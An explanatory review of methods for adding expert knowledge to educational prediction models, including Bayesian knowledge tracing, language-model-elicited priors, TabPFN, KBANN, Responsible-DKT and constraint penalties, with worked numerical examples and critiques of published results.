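The correction works at any sample size, but it increases random error by a factor of 1.4, because dividing by 0.714 also enlarges the chance variation in the recorded share. With 10 pupils, the corrected estimate could easily be 20 points out, so the teacher's expectation of 70% is still useful, and the analyst can use it alongside the correction.

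Expert knowledge of how records go wrong stays useful for longer than expert knowledge of the answer, because the records cannot contradict it. If 70% of answers are right but the answer key rejects 28.6% of those, the marks look the same as if 50% were right and the key were perfect. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, because more marks would fit both equally well.

For the same reason, more pupils' results would not correct a mistake about the key. If the teacher thought the key rejected 20% of right answers, the corrected share would be 62.5% however many pupils took the test. The analyst can reduce this risk by checking some scripts by hand. Checking 100 right answers would give the rejection rate to within about 4.5 percentage points and the true share to within about 4.4. The rejection rate may also differ between classes, since pupils who have just studied decimals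 will write "1/2" less often.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing includes both kinds of knowledge. Its initial-mastery parameter is a belief about the pupil, while the guess and slip parameters describe how answers can misrepresent what the pupil knows. The learning parameter is the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill learns it between one exercise and the next.

Suppose the current probability of mastery is 0.40, the chance of a slip is 0.1 and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.2. A right answer can come about in two ways. The pupil has the skill and does not slip, with probability 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, or lacks the skill and guesses correctly, with probability 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. The new probability of mastery is the first as a share of the total:

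0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

After a wrong answer, the same calculation gives a probability of mastery of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08. The model then allows for learning. If the chance of learning is 0.1, the probability of mastery after the right answer rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, which is the starting point for the next exercise.

Developers usually estimate the four parameters from answer records. These records don't show mastery directly, so very different parameter values can predict the answers about equally well, especially when a skill has few attempts. Some of these values make no sense to a teacher. With a slip of 0.6 and a guess of 0.5, for example, pupils with the skill would answer correctly less often than pupils without it, so a right answer would lower the probability of mastery from 0.40 to 0.35.

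Educators can rule out such fits by setting limits. If slip and guess must both stay below 0.5, pupils with the skill are always more likely to answer correctly than pupils without it, so a right answer always raises the estimate. Knowledge of the exercise can narrow the limits further. For example, a pupil who guesses blindly on a question with four options will be right about a quarter of the time. A developer who is less sure can replace these hard limits with a Beta prior for each parameter.

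The limits on slip and guess must account for errors in the records as well as how pupils answer. Suppose the faulty key rejects 28.6% of all right answers, including lucky guesses. A pupil with the skill then gets the mark with probability 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.64, so the effective slip is 0.36 and the effective guess is 0.14. With these values, a wrong mark lowers mastery from 0.40 to 0.22 instead of 0.08. But a teacher who thinks only about careless mistakes might limit slip to 0.3. Because that is below 0.36, the model would have to attribute some of the rejected answers to missing skills.

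### Language models as a source of priors

Because eliciting priors from experts is slow and expensive, researchers have tried using language models instead. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) did this for linear models such as logistic regression. They described each task to a language model and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. They repeated this with 100 rewordings of the description and combined the answers into one prior.

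Their most convincing test used private data that the language models could not have seen. The task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using 371 labelled days from 78 people. Models with the elicited priors were more accurate than those with an uninformative prior at every training size. They reached the same peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study.

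The uninformative prior gave every weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is a weak baseline. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, included stronger baselines that also pull the weights towards zero but estimate the strength of the pull from the data. With 20 training examples, the language model's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% on sales of New York houses from mid-2026, which were too recent for the model to have memorized. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 examples and disappeared by 100. On 18 further problems, which the researchers selected by a fixed rule, the language model's prior reduced the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 8.8% to 57% on four.

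Language models are better at judging the direction of an effect than its size. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions*, asked three models about heart disease and the strength of concrete. When asked for moderately informative priors, all three gave the right direction for every input, but many of their ranges were too narrow. The priors did not significantly improve predictions, which is expected with 303 patients and 1,030 concrete samples. Where a prior conflicted with the heart data, the researchers could not tell which was wrong. About 46% of the patients in the data had heart disease, far more than in the general population, so the sample may have been biased.

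Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, measured this overconfidence by asking eleven models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. The researchers largely corrected the overconfidence by comparing 30% of the answers with the true values and using the size of the errors to widen the remaining ranges. This method resembles Cooke's use of calibration questions.

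*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) expresses the value of such priors as a number of data points, like the 20 pupils in the teacher's prior. Across six models, a prior was worth about five samples from the population. For health statistics, o4-mini's estimates were closer to the truth than estimates based on samples of five people 74% of the time, but they beat estimates based on samples of 30 people only 38% of the time.

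Asking a language model the same question repeatedly adds little. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in different answers, whether these came from the same model, reworded questions or another company's model. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. An analyst who treats the answers as if they came from 20 independent experts will get a prior that is far too narrow and still has the same bias. One cause of the bias is that the models' answers reflect how an input relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a weight should describe its effect with the other inputs held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms cost more, but an extra bedroom may add little to the price if the floor area stays the same.

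Zou and Liu also tested ways to limit the damage. On one air-quality problem, the prior increased the error by 17.5% when they used the language model's own standard deviations, and by 4.3% when they let the data determine the prior's strength. Letting the data determine the strength protects against priors that conflict with the data, but not against a prior that shares the data's bias.

Comparisons of language models with human experts give mixed results. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) compared language models' priors about psychology with those human experts had already provided. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the experts', and telling a model to act as a specialist in a subfield made no noticeable difference. Lorenz and Fritz had more success with panels of five simulated experts. On the malware questions, a panel run on GPT-5.1 differed from one of the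 human panels by only 5 percentage points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. On sea-level rise, however, the simulated panels' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. These studies measure agreement with experts and do not show whose priors would lead to better predictions.

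Simulated panels also agree too readily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a medical study in which 24 experts had reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions. Llama 3, at its least random setting, gave consistent ratings on all 180, including the 39 on which the experts remained divided. An analyst who used the spread of a simulated panel's ratings to measure uncertainty would miss such disagreements.

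A language model can also help turn what experts know into numbers. Capstick and colleagues added three plain-language facts to the description of the infection task, for example that people with an infection wake more often at night. The priors for those three inputs shifted in the right direction, but accuracy improved only slightly because the language model had already linked the inputs to infection. A teacher could describe a class this way without learning about Beta distributions, but someone would still have to check the resulting numbers.

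### Networks trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN, a neural network for small tables of data, gets its prior from artificial data instead of from experts on the subject. Its developers generated the training data sets, about 130 million of them according to *TabClustPFN* (2026), from random networks of cause and effect. They hid some of the labels in each table and trained TabPFN to predict them from the rest. Its prior therefore consists of general expectations about how columns in a table relate to one another. To use it, an analyst supplies a table of labelled examples and the new cases, and TabPFN predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training.

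*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the original version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 numerical inputs. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026) gives TabPFN's range as up to 10,000 rows and 500 inputs. TabPFN also returns a full probability distribution for each prediction. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), chemists found that it needed no tuning and took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting.

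Zou and Liu tested TabPFN on the same data as the language model's priors. The table shows the root mean squared error with 20 training examples. This measure gives extra weight to large mistakes, and lower values are better.

| Data | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| California houses, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.756 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.878 |
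| New York houses, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.085 |
| California houses, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 0.817 |
| The same, without extreme test cases | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.724 |

TabPFN was the least accurate of the three on the first three data sets, though only slightly. On the real California data it had less than half the error of the others, but a few unusual houses accounted for this advantage. Without those houses, the language model's prior was again the most accurate. An analyst who only needs predictions from a small data set therefore has good reason to try TabPFN as well as a classical prior. Linear models have the advantage that an expert can read and question their weights.

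TabPFN's prior can also be wrong for a particular field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the artificial tables and real lending data can reduce both accuracy and the reliability of the predicted probabilities. Because TabPFN learns about the subject only from the labelled examples, it cannot learn that an answer key rejects "1/2".

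## Building educators' rules into neural networks

An expert can judge the guess and slip parameters of Bayesian knowledge tracing because each describes something a pupil does. The weights of a neural network usually have no such meaning, so nobody can sensibly state a prior for each one. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik addressed this problem in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* with a method called KBANN, in which experts write rules and a program translates them into a network's units and starting weights. Education researchers later used KBANN to model learners, and then added teaching rules to deep knowledge tracing.

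### How KBANN turns rules into a network

A KBANN rule has the form "A is true if B and C are true". One rule's conclusion can be a condition in another rule, as long as the rules do not form a cycle. Each basic fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion becomes a hidden unit, and the final conclusion becomes the output unit. Links connect each rule's conditions to its conclusion.

A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

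output = 1/(1 + e^−(weighted sum − threshold))

The output is close to 1 when the sum is well above the threshold and close to 0 when it is well below. KBANN gives each link that comes from a rule a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires the condition to be false. If a rule requires P conditions to be true, the threshold is 4(P − ½).

For the rule that a pupil understands programming concepts if she uses both loops and conditionals (instructions of the form "if this, do that"), the threshold is 4 × 1.5 = 6. A pupil who uses both produces a sum of 8 and a unit output of 0.88, while a pupil who uses only one produces a sum of 4 and an output of 0.12. If either condition were enough, KBANN would set the threshold at 2, and one condition would give an output of 0.88. Before training, the network therefore gives the same answers as the rules.

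The program then adds inputs that the rules do not mention, and spare hidden units if the user asks for them, so that the network can learn what the experts left out. It also links all units in neighbouring layers, giving the new links weights close to zero. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, then adjusts every weight to reduce errors on the training examples. This can strengthen a new link until it has as much influence as a rule, or weaken an expert's rule until it has almost none.

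In KBANN the rules determine the network's initial weights, but no penalty keeps the weights near those values during training, so the rules are neither hard nor soft constraints. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty of this kind but did not use it in their experiments.

### Rules as a substitute for examples

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, using 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The rules, which came from the biological literature, were so strict that they recognized none of the promoters, but they were still a useful starting point. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with 80 training examples. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final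 error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

The other problem was to find the boundaries of the DNA segments that a cell removes when it makes a protein, using 3,190 examples. KBANN again had a large advantage with small training sets, but with the largest its error rate was two percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that these rules contained too little information, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution.

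The researchers also built networks with the same units and links as KBANN but random starting weights. These recognized promoters less accurately than KBANN did, so the benefit did not come from the layout alone.

### The AutoThinking study

Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*, applied KBANN to data from AutoThinking, a game that teaches computational thinking, which includes breaking a problem into steps and finding errors in a solution. The player guides a mouse through a maze by arranging icons for arrows, loops, conditionals and functions, and tries to collect 76 pieces of cheese without meeting a cat. Of the 427 players, who came from five countries, 364 had a high final score and 63 a low one. The network had to predict each player's score group from nine counts, such as the number of loops the player used and the number of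 times the mouse hit a wall.

The researchers supplied three rules:

- A high final score depends on computational-thinking concepts and skills.
- Concepts depend on the use of conditionals and loops.
- Skills depend on debugging, simulating a solution and using functions.

The rules do not mention cheese. In the training data, the number of small pieces of cheese a player collected had a correlation of 0.887 with the score group, compared with 0.164 for loops and 0.011 for functions. The researchers consider the cheese correlation spurious because a player can collect plenty of cheese using only arrows. They hoped the rules would direct the network towards signs of real skill.

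The KBANN network was more accurate than three ordinary networks. Its accuracy was 84.71%, compared with 83.53% for an ordinary network trained on the same data. The other two ordinary networks also learned from artificial examples, generated with SMOTE or an autoencoder to even out the numbers of high and low scorers.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 85 players, 16 of whom were low scorers.

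| Network | Low scorers it recognized (of 16) | High scorers it recognized (of 69) | Total correct (of 85) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 12 | 59 | 71 | 83.53% |
| With SMOTE examples | 11 | 59 | 70 | 82.35% |
| With autoencoder examples | 11 | 60 | 71 | 83.53% |
| With rules (KBANN) | 13 | 59 | 72 | 84.71% |

With the rules, the network identified one more low scorer. Hooshyar and colleagues report this as a rise in recall, the share of low scorers identified, from 75% to 81%. They conclude that the KBANN network generalizes best, but a difference of one player could easily be chance, and confirming so small a gain would take a much larger test set. A model that predicted a high score for everyone would have been right about 69 players, or 81% of the test set.

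### What the trained network had learned

The researchers also extracted the weights from the trained KBANN network, which predicts a high score when the weighted sum of five hidden units exceeds 4.64. Two of these units come from the rules, and the other three are spare units whose role the network learned during training.

| Hidden unit | Weight in the final score | Main inputs and their weights |
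|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.83 | Conditionals and loops 3.00 each, small cheese 0.25 |
| Skills | 2.00 | Debugging 2.63, simulation 2.34, functions 1.08, big cheese 0.45, small cheese 0.21 |
| Spare unit 1 | 1.77 | Big cheese 0.81, hitting walls 0.23, small cheese 0.09, functions −0.44 |
| Spare unit 2 | 2.42 | Big cheese 0.85, small cheese 0.10, functions −0.44 |
| Spare unit 3 | 2.42 | Big cheese 0.85, small cheese 0.10, functions −0.44 |

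Hooshyar and colleagues take these weights as evidence that the network follows the rules. The largest weights in the concepts unit are still on conditionals and loops, and those in the skills unit are still on debugging and simulation. They also suggest that experts can use the weights to refine their own knowledge, since skills turned out to count for more than concepts.

The same weights show that cheese can still affect the output through several hidden units. If each hidden unit produces a value between 0 and 1, as in KBANN, the concepts and skills units together can contribute at most 2.83, too little for a high score. Spare units 2 and 3 can contribute 4.83 without the rules. Both respond positively to cheese and negatively to functions, which the experts had listed as a sign of skill.

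The cheese count can even activate the two units that come from the rules. The network probably received raw counts, because if every input ran from 0 to 1, no combination of inputs could lift the final sum above 4.64. A player with average counts for cheese, arrows and walls might never use a loop, conditional or function, and never debug or simulate. For that player, the weighted sum would be about 10 for the concepts unit, which has a threshold of 4.6, and about 12.6 for the skills unit, which has a threshold of 8.5. Both units would activate even though the game recorded no sign of the abilities they represent.

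The evidence that the ordinary networks relied on cheese comes from LIME, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME ranked small cheese as the most important input for all three. But the researchers did not apply LIME to the KBANN network, so they examined the two kinds of network with different methods. They also warn that LIME's explanations can leave out an input that the model uses.

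The label is also a problem. The network predicts the game score, and the researchers note that a player can earn a high score with a random strategy that collects a lot of cheese. The amount of cheese collected is therefore a good sign of the score but a poor sign of computational thinking. A model that measured computational thinking perfectly would mispredict every player who scored well without it, and would lose accuracy on this test set. The researchers would need a separate measure of the skill, such as a test outside the game, to find out whether the rules made the network better at recognizing it.

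### Deep knowledge tracing

The AutoThinking network used totals from a game, whereas a tutoring system has to update its estimate after every answer. Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this with a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the pupil's history. After each answer it calculates a new state from the previous one:

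hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

xₜ encodes the latest exercise and whether the pupil answered it correctly, and hₜ is the new state. The network combines hₜ with a description of the next exercise to predict the chance of a correct answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing needs a separate model for each skill, but this network covers all of them, so an answer about fractions can also change the prediction for decimals.

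In the first results, deep knowledge tracing seemed far better than older methods. According to the teaching slides *Module 4*, Xiong and colleagues (2016) then found data points that appeared in both the training and test data. Simpler models remain competitive. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* reports that versions of logistic regression were more accurate than deep models, typically with orders of magnitude fewer parameters.

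Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, note that deep knowledge tracing predicts recorded answers quite well but often gives inconsistent estimates of pupils' mastery of individual skills when a tutoring system uses it. They suspect the loss function causes this. The usual loss depends only on how well the network predicts the next answer. It does not require the estimate for fractions to rise when a pupil gets a fraction question right, and sometimes the estimate falls. A tutoring system that relied on that estimate might send the pupil back to exercises she had already mastered.

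### Adding teaching rules to deep knowledge tracing

Hooshyar and colleagues designed Responsible-DKT, the model they trained on the Estonian mathematics data, to make these estimates more consistent. The model, published in April 2026, adds two teaching rules to a recurrent network. Two right answers in a row activate a "mastered" rule, and three wrong answers on the same skill or quiz activate a "not mastered" rule. Earlier research on mastery learning suggests that a pupil typically needs about seven opportunities to master a skill, but the researchers chose lower thresholds because many of their pupils had made few attempts.

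The model also has a pathway that averages its records of the pupil's earlier attempts at the same skill or quiz. Each record includes whether the answer was right. In simplified form, the prediction is

p = σ(r + w₁M + w₂N + a)

where r is the contribution of the recurrent network and a that of the averages. M is 1 when the "mastered" rule is active and 0 otherwise, and N does the same for "not mastered". The function σ converts the sum from log odds to a probability. Suppose r + a is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. If the pupil then activates the "not mastered" rule and its weight is −1, the sum falls to −0.6 and the probability to 35%.

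Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ along with all the others, so the data can make a rule almost irrelevant. A developer who trusts the rules more can fix their weights. These rules contain variables, unlike KBANN's, so a single rule applies to every skill and every point in a pupil's history. The software builds a separate network of calculations for each pupil's sequence, but all the networks share the same weights.

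### Results on the Estonian data

After removing pupils with fewer than two attempts, the researchers used 105 pupils for training, 15 for deciding when to stop training and 30 for testing. They varied the amount of training data and the number of attempts per pupil, up to 475. They compared Responsible-DKT with Classic-DKT, an ordinary version of deep knowledge tracing, and with a version of their own model without the rules. The table shows four of the 12 settings. Recall here is the share of incorrect attempts that a model predicted would be incorrect.

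| Training data | Attempts per pupil | AUC: Classic-DKT | AUC: without rules | AUC: Responsible-DKT | Recall: Classic-DKT | Recall: Responsible-DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 10 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Up to 475 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 100% | Up to 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 100% | Up to 475 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

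Responsible-DKT had the highest AUC in all 12 settings, from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for Classic-DKT. These differences are much larger than the one-player gain in the AutoThinking study, but they come from a single group of 30 test pupils, and the paper reports no uncertainty intervals.

The paper also states that Responsible-DKT was better at catching wrong answers in every setting, but its own figures show higher recall in only ten of the 12 settings. In one of the other two, with 10% of the training data and at most ten attempts per pupil, its recall was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for Classic-DKT. The published rates fit a test set with about 49 wrong answers, of which Responsible-DKT caught nine and Classic-DKT 23. Its accuracy was also lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.84. Responsible-DKT still had the higher AUC because it ranked the answers better, but it seldom put the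 chance of a right answer below 50%, the cut-off for predicting a wrong one. A different cut-off might solve the problem, but a developer would need data to choose it, and this setting has little.

The researchers also measured inconsistency, the share of changes in the predictions that went the wrong way, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one. On the longest sequences it was 0.36 for Responsible-DKT and 0.44 for both other models, while changes in random directions would give about 0.5. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the rules are meant to move predictions the right way.

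One of the paper's graphs follows a single pupil through a series of fraction exercises, and Responsible-DKT reacts to each answer much more sharply than Classic-DKT. For this illustration, however, the researchers fixed the weights of the rules and let a single answer activate them, so the graph shows what such rules can do rather than how the tested model behaved.

### What the comparison without rules left out

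The version of Responsible-DKT without rules seems to lack the averaging pathway as well as the two teaching rules. Hooshyar and colleagues count the pathway as one of the rules, and their list of the parts this version kept includes the encoding of the inputs, the recurrent layers and the output function, but not the averages. They write that the two models differ only in the rules, so any difference in performance must come from them. If so, the comparison does not show how much the teaching rules alone contributed.

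If so, the comparison cannot show how much the teaching rules contributed on their own, because the gain could come mostly from the averages. An older method, performance factor analysis, predicts answers from little more than a pupil's past successes and failures, so an average of past results is a useful predictor even without a neural network. Classic-DKT has to learn to keep such an average in its hidden state, which may be difficult with only 105 training pupils. The researchers found that the averaging pathway was active more often and more strongly than either teaching rule, and they conclude that the model relies mainly on it.

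The effect of adding training data also raises doubts. KBANN's advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, as expected if rules make up for missing data. But for sequences of up to ten attempts, Responsible-DKT's lead over Classic-DKT grew from 0.07 to 0.11 as the training data increased from 10% to 100%. This would be less surprising if Responsible-DKT benefited mainly from an additional summary of each pupil's answers, which remains useful with any amount of data. However, even the full training set is small, so the trend is weak evidence.

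Testing a version with the averages but without the two teaching rules would settle the question. The rules use only recorded answers, which the recurrent network already receives, so they can supply a pattern the network would otherwise have to learn, but they add no new information about the pupil.

### The case for rules that teachers can read

The argument for these models includes fairness and transparency as well as accuracy. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) points out that data from schools can carry existing inequalities into a model's decisions. It cites the algorithm that produced A-level grades in the United Kingdom, which was systematically biased against certain students and schools. It also argues that methods such as LIME, which explain a model after training, may misrepresent how the model reached a decision. If developers build explicit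 rules into the model, teachers can examine and dispute at least some of its assumptions.

Responsible-DKT lets people check and change its rules to a degree. A teacher who thinks that two right answers are too few to show mastery can ask for a higher threshold, and researchers can check how often each rule affects predictions. Hooshyar and colleagues stress that accuracy matters early in a sequence, when a tutoring system has little other information and a wrong prediction may lead it to set exercises at the wrong level. In the first third of the longest sequences, Responsible-DKT mispredicted 14.4% of attempts, compared with 18.9% for Classic-DKT.

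They also acknowledge that they used simple rules and a single data set, and that they did not compare the model with newer forms of knowledge tracing. The explicit rules cover only part of the calculation. The recurrent network still contributes to every prediction, and its weights are no easier for a teacher to interpret than those of Classic-DKT. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)* (2025) describes the use of deep knowledge tracing outside research as limited, so few teachers have had the chance to try such models.

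### Combining a network with an expert's model

An independent group instead gave the neural network the predictions of a complete expert model. In *Infusing Expert Knowledge Into a Deep Neural Network Using Attention Mechanism*, Tato and Nkambou (2022) worked with Logic-Muse, a tutoring system for logical reasoning. Experts had already built a Bayesian network for it, a diagram of how 28 reasoning skills influence one another, with a starting probability for each. The Bayesian network contains information that is not explicit in the pupils' answers, such as which skills depend on which.

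After each answer, the Bayesian network estimates the learner's mastery of the 16 skills that the exercises test. An attention mechanism in the neural network compares these estimates with the neural network's own and learns how much weight to give them. The researchers tested this on 294 people who had each completed 48 exercises, using 20% of them as the test set. The Bayesian network alone was right 69% of the time and deep knowledge tracing 74%. The combined model was right 82% of the time, averaged over 20 runs.

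Most of the improvement came from difficult skills, such as recognizing that "if it rains, the street gets wet" and "the street is wet" do not prove that it rained. Right answers on these skills were rare, and deep knowledge tracing almost never predicted them. Its F1 score for right answers was zero on seven of the eight difficult skills, while the combined model scored between 0.43 and 0.80 on all eight. The expert model helped little with easy skills, where wrong answers were rare. The combined model's F1 score for wrong answers was zero on five of the eight easy skills and no higher than 0.19 on the others. A tutoring system using the combined model would therefore miss most of the learners who struggle with skills that others find easy.

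In Logic-Muse, the researchers added the expert's estimates and the attention mechanism together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. A second experiment separated them, using a network that rated the maturity of people's moral reasoning from 678 transcribed answers. The expert knowledge consisted of written descriptions of the five levels, which a program compared with each answer. The network alone was right 53% of the time. Adding the comparison scores as ordinary inputs raised this to 62%, and the attention mechanism raised it to 65%. On about 136 test answers, that is roughly 12 more correct ratings from the expert knowledge and four more from the attention mechanism.

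## Constraining what a model may learn during training

In KBANN and Responsible-DKT, training can weaken an expert's rule until it hardly affects the predictions. To prevent this, a developer can penalize the model for breaking the rule or build a model that cannot break it.

### Penalties for broken rules

The soft form of a constraint adds one term to the training objective:

total loss = data loss + λ × violation

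This is the rule term of von Rueden and colleagues' general objective, with λ as its weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, used such penalties for medical rules, one of which is that the risk of cardiovascular disease increases with systolic blood pressure above 129.5. For each patient x above this threshold, the program makes a copy x̃ with a higher pressure and no other changes. The violation is

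max(0, f(x) − f(x̃) + δ)

where f is the predicted risk and δ is the smallest increase that avoids a penalty. With δ = 0.01, an increase in predicted risk from 0.30 to 0.35 costs nothing, while a fall to 0.25 gives a violation of 0.06. As with the lake rule, the penalty needs no label for the copy.

*DIKT* (2026) applies a similar penalty to knowledge tracing. The predicted chance of success on an exercise should rise with the model's estimate of the skill it tests. Two more terms push the prediction towards 0 when the skill estimate is 0 and towards 1 when it is 1. These two terms do not account for lucky guesses and slips, which Bayesian knowledge tracing does, but they are soft penalties, so the data can still outweigh them.

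### Semantic loss for logical rules

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, devised a penalty for rules written in logic. The network gives a probability pᵢ for each of several yes-or-no statements. The program treats these as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of this sum:

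semantic loss = −log Σ (∏ pᵢ over true statements × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over false ones)

Suppose teachers state that any pupil who can add fractions with different denominators can also find a common denominator. The network gives a probability of 0.8 that a certain pupil can add such fractions and 0.5 that she can find a common denominator. She breaks the rule only if she can do the first but not the second, which has a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The outputs therefore satisfy the rule with probability 0.6, and the loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

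Training can reduce this loss to 0.08 by raising the second probability to 0.9, or to 0.05 by lowering the first to 0.1. The rule does not determine which change is right, so the choice depends on the labels, including their faults, and reasoning shortcuts remain possible.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The rule is useful because the program can apply it to images without labels. If the network gives a probability of 0.5 to both "3" and "8", it satisfies the rule with a probability of only 0.5, so the penalty pushes it towards a single digit. With 100 labelled images, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%.

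Most of this gain came from the unlabelled images, which the ordinary network did not use. Another network, which used them with a general penalty on uncertain predictions and no logical rule, reached 96.3%, so the logical form added about two percentage points. Its main advantage is that it also works for complicated rules, such as requiring the outputs to form a valid path through a road network, although calculating the loss then takes more advanced software.

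### Models that can only rise with an input

A monotonic model is one whose output never falls when a chosen input rises, or never rises when it rises. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a common way to build a neural network with this property. Each unit calculates

y = φ(w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ + … + b)

where φ is a function that never decreases. Because the squared weights cannot be negative, raising an input can never lower the unit's output, and the same is true of any chain of such units. If the output should rise with only some of the inputs, the developer can leave the first-layer weights of the others unrestricted. With a suitable φ, these networks can still approximate any monotonic function.

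In education, *A Dual-Fusion Cognitive Diagnosis Framework for Open Student Learning Environments* (2024) keeps weights non-negative so that a more capable student always has a higher predicted chance of answering correctly. Programs for boosted decision trees can apply a similar constraint by rejecting splits that would violate the required direction of an input's effect and limiting the values each branch can predict, as Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*

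### An example with four pass rates

The simplest monotonic model is a list of numbers that cannot decrease from one to the next. Suppose a school records pass rates for pupils who attended 0, 1, 2 or 3 practice sessions, and its teachers are sure that practice does not lower the pass rate.

| Sessions | Pupils | Recorded pass rate | Best non-decreasing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
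| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The fall from 0.60 to 0.50 breaks the rule. Replacing both rates with their average, (6 + 5)/20 = 0.55, gives the non-decreasing rates with the smallest squared error, counting every pupil equally. The fall amounts to a single pupil, so it could easily be due to chance. If the two true rates are similar, pooling reduces the typical random error from about 0.16 to 0.11.

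A soft constraint would only shrink the fall. If a and b are the fitted rates after one and two sessions, the program could minimize

10(a − 0.6)² + 10(b − 0.5)² + λ(a − b)²

With λ = 5 the rates become 0.575 and 0.525, and with λ = 45 they become 0.555 and 0.545. If each group had 100 pupils instead of 10, λ = 5 would leave the rates at about 0.595 and 0.505, because a soft constraint, like a prior, has less influence when there are more data. The hard constraint sets both rates to 0.55 however many pupils there are, so the fitted rates would not show a real drop if the second session introduced a new method that confused pupils for a while.

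Now suppose a marking error has lowered every recorded rate by 0.10. A constraint can correct only errors that violate it, and this error leaves the order of the rates unchanged. The constraint therefore pools the middle two rates exactly as before, and all four fitted rates remain 0.10 too low.

Even when a biased record violates the constraint, the fit may change the wrong numbers. If a faulty answer key affected only the pupils with three sessions and lowered their rate from 0.70 to 0.45, the best non-decreasing fit would give 0.48 to every group that had practised. This would barely improve the faulty rate, and it would lower the two unaffected rates from 0.60 and 0.50 because they come from fewer pupils.

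### Choosing the weight, and choosing between hard and soft

Zhang and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and instead varied δ, which controls how strict the rules are. With very little training data, accuracy rose from 63.4% at δ = 0 to 68.9% at δ = 0.05, then fell to 67.1% at δ = 0.1. More often, developers try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on a validation set. *DIM* (2025), which penalizes a network for departing from an expected trend, reports that moderate weights worked best. As in expert-augmented machine learning, however, tuning on validation data that share the training data's bias will produce too low a weight.

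Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalty weights are also a poor way to meet a fixed requirement. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. Of those six, the weight that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%.

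Their alternative, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the weight during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × shortfall)

The shortfall is the distance below the target, and it is negative when the model exceeds the target. The weight therefore grows while the model is below the target and shrinks while it is above. The developer still has to choose the step size η, but the model reached the target with 15 of the 20 values on the same grid, with an accuracy of 84%. Each run took about 5% longer. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight.

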